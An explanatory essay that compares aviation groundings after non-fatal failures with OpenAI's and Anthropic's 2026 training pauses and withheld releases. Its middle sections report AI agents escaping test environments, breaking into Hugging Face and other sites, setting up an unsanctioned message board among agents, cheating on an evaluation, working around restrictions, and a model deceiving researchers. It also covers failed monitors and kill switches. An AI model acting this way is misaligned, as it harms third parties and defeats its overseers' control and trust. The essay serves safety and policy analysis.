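# Should AI developers halt deployment after near misses? The comparison with grounding aircraft

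## The question and its terms

Grounding is an order or decision that every aircraft of a type stop flying until its operators meet a stated condition. Regulators can ground aircraft before anyone has died. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The pilots landed safely, and FlightGlobal reported that nobody was seriously injured. The next day the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded all 737-9s with such a panel, 171 aircraft worldwide.

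In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted on outside computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody died, and both developers paused some of their work. If a regulator can ground an entire aircraft type after a fault that killed nobody, should someone halt the deployment of an AI model for the same reason?

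"Nobody died" is true of loss-of-control incidents like these, in which a system acts outside the limits its developers set, but not of AI as a whole. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI for wrongful death over chatbot conversations that preceded suicides.

### Accident, serious incident and near miss

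Aviation takes its vocabulary from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil flight. The European Union's law on air accident investigation, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), follows it closely. An accident is an occurrence between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it. It must also have one of three results: someone is fatally or seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that impairs its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair, or the aircraft is missing or cannot be reached. Serious injuries include almost any broken bone and any injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital.

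Most accidents in this sense kill nobody. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for Annex 13, counted 85 accidents in scheduled commercial aviation in 2025, of which four were fatal. ICAO put the deaths at 387, including 260 in one crash. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts accidents separately under its own definition, which sets a minimum repair cost for damage. It found that the most common accidents that year were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. The loss of the 737-9's door panel also counts as an accident under Annex 13's clause on structural failure. An event with "no deaths" can therefore be anything from a scare to an accident that wrecks the aircraft and badly injures passengers.

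A serious incident is an incident whose circumstances show "a high probability of an accident". The British guidance, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), gives typical examples: a fire that the crew put out, a pilot falling ill at the controls and an aircraft only just clearing a mountain. An older wording of Annex 13, which Malta's BAAI reproduces in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, includes a note that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

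That leaves investigators to judge the probability of something that did not happen. Annex 13 has offered a method since 2020, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains it. The investigator first looks for a credible path from the event to an accident, considering the realistic outcome rather than the worst imaginable one. If there is one, the investigator examines the remaining defences and ignores those that had already failed. The defences are effective if several would have had to fail together. They are limited if few or none remained, or if only "providence" prevented the accident. An event is classified as a serious incident if an accident was credible and the defences were limited. Otherwise, it is an ordinary incident.

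The Bureau's worked examples show how much the classification depends on the second step. If two aircraft are on a collision course and the pilots avoid each other by following their warning systems' instructions, that is probably an ordinary incident. If the same aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other and the controller notices only at that moment, it is a serious incident. The same engine failure in a single-engined aircraft is an incident over an airfield but a serious incident over a city.

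The EU regulation's definitions do not include "near miss". Swiss investigators use the phrase in SUST's *Definition of a serious incident* for one example, two aircraft that come too close. Safety researchers use it more broadly for an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. Wei and Heim (2026) apply that broader sense to AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They count both events that caused harm and near misses as incidents, and they note that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

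Incidents without deaths include near misses and also events that did damage or injured people. The hacking by OpenAI's agents is one of the harmful events, because the agents did break into companies' systems. It was a near miss only in relation to something worse that the same agents might have done.

Annex 13's definitions apply only once somebody has boarded an aircraft intending to fly. When a fire broke out on a parked, empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow in July 2013, it therefore counted as neither an accident nor a serious incident, and the annex required no investigation. The international pilots' federation objects to this in IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), arguing that the same fire in the air would have been a grave matter. An AI model under test is in much the same position as that 787, because a definition that applied only after release to customers would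 miss anything the model did before release.

### Approving the design, the aircraft and the fleet

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is approval of the design. Before issuing one, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency sets the rules that the particular design must meet, agrees with the manufacturer on how to demonstrate compliance, inspects prototypes, and authorises and oversees flight tests. The FAA issues a production certificate for the factory once it is satisfied that the company can keep building aircraft that match the design.

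Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe this as verification that the individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in safe condition. However, under the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with an approved factory may obtain the certificate "without further showing". An aircraft with a manufacturing defect can therefore be certified and delivered to an airline.

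Partly for that reason, the regulator keeps monitoring the fleet after approval for as long as the type is in service, which the FAA calls *Continued Operational Safety*. When it finds a problem, its main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying an aircraft type.

### How a directive grounds a type, and how the grounding ends

Under the US rules, eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design before it issues a directive. Neither finding requires that anyone has been harmed. The second distinguishes a fleet problem from a defect in a single aircraft, for which the draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* tells staff to use another remedy.

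The information often comes from the manufacturer, which must by law report failures and defects it learns of and develop design changes to correct an unsafe condition. An FAA panel called a Corrective Action Review Board then decides whether the condition is unsafe and needs a directive. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. This process can take months.

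An emergency directive takes effect before public comment rather than after it. The FAA sends it directly to the known owners and operators, and it binds each of them on receipt. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, the agency then publishes an identical text, normally within 30 days, so that the directive binds everyone else as well.

In January 2024 the emergency procedure took about a day. The FAA began collecting data on 5 January, the day of the blowout. On 6 January it found an unsafe condition, issued a directive and alerted regulators abroad. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) was based on the risk of losing another panel, which "could result in injury to passengers and crew", the panel striking the aircraft, or the pilots losing control. It prohibited further flight until the operator had inspected the aircraft and made all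 necessary corrections using a method approved by a named FAA office. The only exception was for unpressurised flights under a special permit, which would let an airline move an empty aircraft to a repair base. Each flight in defiance of the order would have been a separate violation of the law.

On 18 January the FAA published the order for everyone as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) and invited comments until 4 March. It said the risk to the flying public justified skipping the usual consultation. It estimated that inspection would take up to eight hours' work, or $680, for each of the 144 aircraft on the US register, and said it had no firm data on the cost of repairs. The estimate left out the airlines' losses while the aircraft were grounded, which were surely larger.

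The directive set a condition instead of an end date, and on 6 January nobody knew how to meet it because there was no approved inspection method yet. Boeing wrote the instructions. The FAA approved a first version on 8 January, then replaced that approval with a letter of 24 January, *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*. Airlines that had already used Boeing's instructions of 12 January had to do additional inspections. In the letter, the FAA found that the method gave an acceptable level of safety and would return the panel to its approved design. The FAA also required inspection reports to be sent to Boeing.

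From then on, each 737-9 went back into operation as its operator finished the work on it. "Return to service" means the evidence and approval that a halted system needs before it may operate again. The FAA's approval covered only its own directive, so any foreign regulator that had issued a directive had to give its own approval.

The FAA labelled its order an interim action and kept open the possibility of a further rule. Its manual distinguishes short-term measures, such as repeated inspections, from a permanent fix that ends the need for them. A permanent fix must normally go through public comment, even when the short-term measure did not. Operators may propose another way of making the aircraft safe, which the FAA can accept or refuse. For certain repairs, the directive let Boeing staff with delegated authority approve such alternatives, an arrangement with a troubled history on the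 737 MAX.

### What an AI developer can stop

"Halting AI" can mean at least three things, and they differ in who bears the cost.

Withdrawal means taking a model already in use away from its users, or replacing it with an earlier version. Fortune (2026) reported one case, in which access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, not because of a near miss. The nearest counterpart in aviation is a grounding, because people who depend on the product lose it overnight. But the 737-9s differed from one another, so an inspection could clear one and hold back the next. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they would all share any fault, the FAA's second finding would be true almost automatically, and no copy could return before the rest. An inspection would have to examine the setting, which does vary and includes the tools a model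 can use, the permissions its users give it and the monitoring around it. Withdrawal is also simple only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because a company cannot recall copies of a model it has published for others to download.

A developer can also withhold a finished model from release. Customers lose nothing they already had, and most of the burden falls on the developer. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, it had not released the model. About two months later, US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The aviation counterpart is a type certificate that the regulator has not granted. An airliner stays out of service until its manufacturer has shown that the design complies, so withholding is normal in aviation and needs no incident to justify it. Fortune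 described US officials in mid-2026 restricting and selectively releasing AI models with few rules, whereas a type certificate has published requirements.

A training pause stops the training or internal testing of an unreleased model. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The nearest equivalent in aviation is a halt to test flights of a prototype. The match is rough because training changes the model, so a training pause interrupts the design work as well as the tests.

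The escape of OpenAI's agents from a locked test environment most closely resembles a prototype aircraft leaving its test range, and the direct response to that is to stop the test flights. Grounding the airline fleet as well would require finding that the aircraft already in service probably share the fault. For AI, the question is whether the models people already use would behave the same way if given similar tools and a similar opportunity.

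## What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after the incidents of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped tests, training runs and releases. Almost everything they stopped was internal. Outsiders noticed some of the worst problems before the developers did.

### Warning signs at OpenAI from May to July

On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report begins with a routine training run on 8 May. OpenAI had mistakenly given an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from online files in an environment with no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way out of the environment but did not find one. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a different file and left a note on a shared internal service asking any other agent to upload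 it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board even though OpenAI meant them to work alone.

Agents reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden access at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the board existed.

A security alarm went off on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that its agents were exchanging messages and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued until 4 July, when their traffic brought down the shared service.

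OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI had put the service back into use on too little evidence, because the responders had repaired a compromised server without understanding that agents in separate runs were cooperating. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon made another.

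Under the aviation method for classifying incidents, investigators ignore defences that have already failed. The barrier between the agents and the internet had failed a month before 27 June, so by then few defences remained except the staff who could stop the run. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that several warnings were missed or not acted on. An OpenAI employee, quoted by Time and then in a letter from US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

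### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents went there to cheat on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Some agents already had the answer they needed but continued anyway, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

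Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's report, gives a total of 17,613 recorded actions and says that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents also used the services of other companies, of which Forlini (2026) counts four in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

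The incident did real damage to Hugging Face, but one part of it was closer to a near miss. On 13 July, agents altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software. The proposal was closed before anything reached production. If the altered code had gone into a live service that many developers depend on, the harm could have spread well beyond one company, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were trying to cause that.

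Hugging Face was the first to detect and report the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, triggered by separate activity in which agents were attacking its research systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI had first noticed a problem 11 days after the escape and disclosed it publicly after 13.

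OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI tuned the monitors knowing what the agents had done. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident alongside Redwood Research, another research group. It worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable.

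### When the first pause happened, and why

News reports disagree about the date of OpenAI's first pause. Condon (2026), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places it in July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, which suggests the pause had not yet begun. On the same day, Heath (2026) wrote in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause had already begun.

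OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, largely settles the timing. It describes "a two-week pause" in the past tense, so the pause had ended by 18 August and must have begun by 4 August. The first halts after the intrusion certainly came in July. The training pause began in late July or the first days of August, and the public heard about it on 18 August.

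OpenAI imposed the July halts in stages. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of its research environment off from the internet. It also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and soon restored a more limited version. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of internal research models behind the intrusion and locked away their weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version of the family, which staff had found still running with little traffic.

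The FAA could count the 737-9s that its grounding order covered, but OpenAI took nine days to shut down every version of one model family inside its own company. OpenAI's plan of action includes new tools for identifying and halting evaluations quickly.

The two-week pause mattered more commercially because it covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations, and work on products for customers, continued. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, and still was on 26 August.

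OpenAI had a second reason for this halt, besides the incident. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. It paused part of the work on Astra and told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A halt prompted by a model's capabilities is more like refusing a type certificate to a new aircraft design than grounding a fleet.

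OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. This is accurate but a little narrow, because on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, picked up material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

OpenAI required research work to move into more isolated environments with tighter limits on internet access before it could resume. It also began to require automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above was trained or evaluated with tools. If the monitoring system raises a severe alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the run. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence that the model behaves as intended. OpenAI reviewed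 each workload and decided for itself when to restart it. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, and experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing.

### September: a second breach and a second pause

In early September, about four weeks after the finding on Astra's cyber capability, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026).

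An older incident became public the same week. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had again been looking for somewhere to leave messages. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) dates the takeover only to earlier in the year, so disclosure probably took months. On 9 September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found that the agents had reached at least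 a dozen other sites. OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. By the Associated Press's count, its next pause came more than two weeks later, after a different event.

On Sunday 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Its task involved searching the web, but OpenAI had meant it to search only a stored copy. The known harm is slight, but the escape is significant because it happened two months after the Hugging Face incident and under the new controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case (the argument for why the run was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports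 that the security upgrades made after July had not been enough, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run. Within six days it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. This was broader than the August pause, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI would not restart until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and its testers had made further attempts to break the system's defences.

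OpenAI gave the breach of 20 September as its reason for the second pause, but some headlines linked the pause to other incidents. On Friday 25 September, hours before announcing the pause, the company said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Condon wrote. The department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, and the Commission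 said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information. The agencies and the public learned of the incidents weeks or months after they happened.

Fortune reported on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The number is small, but OpenAI had ruled out this kind of harm to customers in the Hugging Face incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, and what customers lost

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside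 its assigned tasks.

OpenAI withheld the product after its own staff found the fault before release, giving up what it had expected to be a major improvement in working without human help. OpenAI set "the bar" itself, unlike the requirements for a type certificate, which a regulator sets.

OpenAI apparently did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol after July, although the model, which customers were already using, had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI argued that the agents under test had run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In an experiment after the incident, it gave models the instructions and software used in its products, and their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its auto-review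 tool, which uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

That is the right kind of evidence, because it bears on whether the fault exists in the product people use. But the results are preliminary, come from OpenAI, and cover one evaluation. OpenAI recommends auto-review to its customers, which implies that some work without it. The experiment also tested the setting around the model, so a customer who changes that setting may bring some of the behaviour back.

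It is less clear whether the September pause affected customers. OpenAI's wording covered the use of its "most capable models" with tools, which could include GPT-6 Astra, by then on the market. But the breach had occurred in OpenAI's training environment, and on 29 September Gangwar still described GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna as recent launches, so customers appear to have kept access to them.

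There was one earlier halt to a model in internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI on 20 July, describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a small example of how a grounding should end, with a repair aimed at the observed fault.

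The only clear withdrawal of a product from the public in 2026 came in June, before any of the July disclosures, when the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable over cybersecurity concerns. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the two sides reached an agreement two weeks later. Fable returned slightly less useful, with a new safeguard that Anthropic admitted would refuse some harmless requests.

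### What came before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It gave no date for resuming, and said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

In mid-November OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the second pause began. The release does not show when training restarted, because a developer can build a new model partly on training it finished before a pause. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and found it strong in science. These results do not show that the repair worked, because the September conditions concerned containment.

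With the 737-9, the regulator judged whether the manufacturer's method was good enough. Under its September conditions, OpenAI would validate its own repair, run the additional tests and decide whether the results were good enough. That decision may be careful and correct, but outsiders can check it only against the evidence OpenAI chooses to publish.

### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said AI systems under test had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intrusions had gone undetected at the time, so Anthropic probably took longer to disclose them than OpenAI's 13 days. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during tests, according to Axios'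 *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

ABC News reported in August that only OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test onto the internet. In the other incidents, the testers had given the model internet access, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI said the same of its own models in the British tests, where the institute had deliberately left the internet available so that the agents could find their own tools. Better isolation would do little to stop a model from misusing access it is supposed to have. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's behavior to "motivated reasoning", saying the model started out believing it was in a simulation and kept believing it after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

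Anthropic responded by pausing some training for several weeks, which it revealed around the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) lists the safeguards the company described: a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test, ends the task and alerts a human, and a default ban on most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April, and it asked METR for an outside review. The company no longer had a rule requiring such a pause. It had once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it had rolled back this commitment in February.

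Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during more ordinary work on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

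In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times say that the tip was marked as spam and that it took two months for anyone to detect the episode and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did almost no harm, but a more plausible one might have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. The case also weakens the assumption that trouble begins with the most advanced models, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model, released in 2025, that customers were already using.

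Suspending internet access for evaluations keeps Claude off other people's websites while Anthropic tests it. But the tests may then show less about how Claude behaves in use, since many customers use it with a live connection and a model may behave differently without one. The suspension did not apply to customers.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its longest scheduled halt of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days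 before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, so it was a precaution, and it shows that a developer can stop expensive work without a near miss.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that a six-week delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about a sixteenth of its length. The difference is not surprising if research continues inside the company and rivals keep training. This is a modelled estimate, and it covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix the kind of weakness that OpenAI missed in May, the benefit would be better safeguards, which the estimate does not measure.

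The main halts compare as follows.

| Event | Harm | What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion, July | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and private data taken | ExploitGym and the research models involved | ExploitGym still disabled in late August | Case-by-case review under new controls |
| OpenAI: the same intrusion and Astra's cyber rating | As above; none attributed to Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
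| OpenAI: breach of 20 September | Agent reached a public chatbot service | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | No end date set | Gap confirmed closed; further security testing |
| OpenAI: internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in testing | The model's release | Cancelled | None |
| Anthropic: incidents disclosed in July | Three outside companies hacked | Higher-risk training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Safeguards added; no fixed condition reported |
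| Anthropic: website actions disclosed on 9 October | A false police tip; otherwise minimal, by Anthropic's account | Live internet access in internal evaluations | No end date reported | None reported |
| Anthropic: measures of 30 November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Better misuse filters, for releases |

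## Aircraft grounded although nobody had died: 2013, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop in 2026 and when to restart it. In civil aviation, regulators make those decisions, and since 2013 they have grounded airliners at least three times after failures that killed nobody: the Boeing 787 in January 2013, the Boeing 737-9 in January 2024 and the Airbus A320 family in November 2025. Each time, the regulators knew what could go wrong and which aircraft were at risk, but could not yet fully explain why the failure had happened.

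### Two battery failures on the Boeing 787

On 7 January 2013, cleaners aboard a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston noticed smoke in the rear cabin after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened an equipment bay under the floor and found two small flames on a battery. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one received a minor burn. The airline had taken delivery of the aircraft 18 days earlier. The fullest account is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

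The 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. In Boston, a short circuit inside one cell heated it until its own chemical reactions kept raising its temperature and pressure, a process called thermal runaway. The heat then caused thermal runaway in the other seven cells.

Four days later the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems and said further action was possible, but the aircraft kept flying. On 16 January the other battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 shortly after take-off in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day without waiting for an order. The FAA issued an emergency directive later that day, Japan's regulator followed on 17 January, and other countries did the same.

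The world fleet still had only about 50 aircraft, and the FAA counted six on the US register. In its order, the agency described the cause as "currently under investigation". It barred further flight until operators had modified the battery system, or taken other action, by a method the FAA approved, but no such method existed yet. In a statement that day, the FAA (2013) said operators had to demonstrate that the batteries were safe.

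A columnist at the trade publication AIN was glad that "no one had to die" before the FAA acted, but questioned whether an emergency directive was the right way to ground a fleet. The objection has some force because airlines had no approved repair to carry out, so the order was simply a ban. But the FAA had good reason to think the design itself was at fault. When it agreed to lithium-ion batteries on the 787 in 2007, it set nine special conditions, one of which required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The Boston battery had failed to meet that condition, whatever had started the short circuit.

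### How far the prediction missed

Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. By the time of the second failure, the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures in that time was about 0.005.

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). For λ = 0.0052, that is about 0.0000135, or 1 in 74,000. The chance of even a single failure was only about 1 in 193.

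Each aircraft carries two of these batteries. If Boeing's figure applied to each battery separately, the exposure doubles and the chance of two or more failures rises to about 1 in 19,000, which is still very small. The failures may also not have been independent, because a manufacturing defect could have affected many batteries at once, which would be a further reason to ground the fleet. The observed rate was one failure per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they made the predicted rate very hard to believe.

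The FAA included no such calculation in its order. It justified the order on the grounds that heat damage, smoke and leaking flammable electrolyte could harm critical systems and start a fire in the electrical compartment.

The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, made the prediction. It had about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design in service, none of which had ever vented, and it used a statistical method to estimate a failure rate from that record. The NTSB accepted the method as normal industry practice but found no documented comparison between the working conditions of industrial cells and airliner cells. Altitude changes, for example, put stresses on a cell that it would never undergo on the ground.

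Boeing had also underestimated how bad a failure would be. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery to create a short circuit. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit would produce smoke from one cell and no fire. Boeing therefore held short circuits to the certification guidance's limit for "hazardous" events such as smoke, once in 10 million flight hours, instead of the stricter limit for "catastrophic" events such as fire, once in a billion.

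That conclusion rested on a single test, run below the battery's maximum operating temperature. The battery tested differed from the final product and lacked the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. Japanese investigators later ran the nail test on three batteries. The failure spread from cell to cell in two of them, both grounded as they would be in service.

### A return without a root cause

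On 12 March 2013, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for testing a redesigned battery, and on 19 April it approved the redesign. Its directive setting out the conditions for return to flight took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. Each aircraft needed new batteries, new chargers, and an enclosure and duct for each battery before it could fly again.

Some of the changes made a cell less likely to fail. The charger worked within a narrower voltage range, and Boeing tightened the manufacturing checks. Extra insulation made it harder for one failing cell to set off the next. The most important change, in case both of these measures failed, was to seal each battery inside a stainless steel enclosure with a titanium duct to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery overheats, a thin metal disc bursts and the gas goes overboard. The FAA's special conditions had never required such an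 enclosure. Its main advantage is that it should work whatever causes the short circuit.

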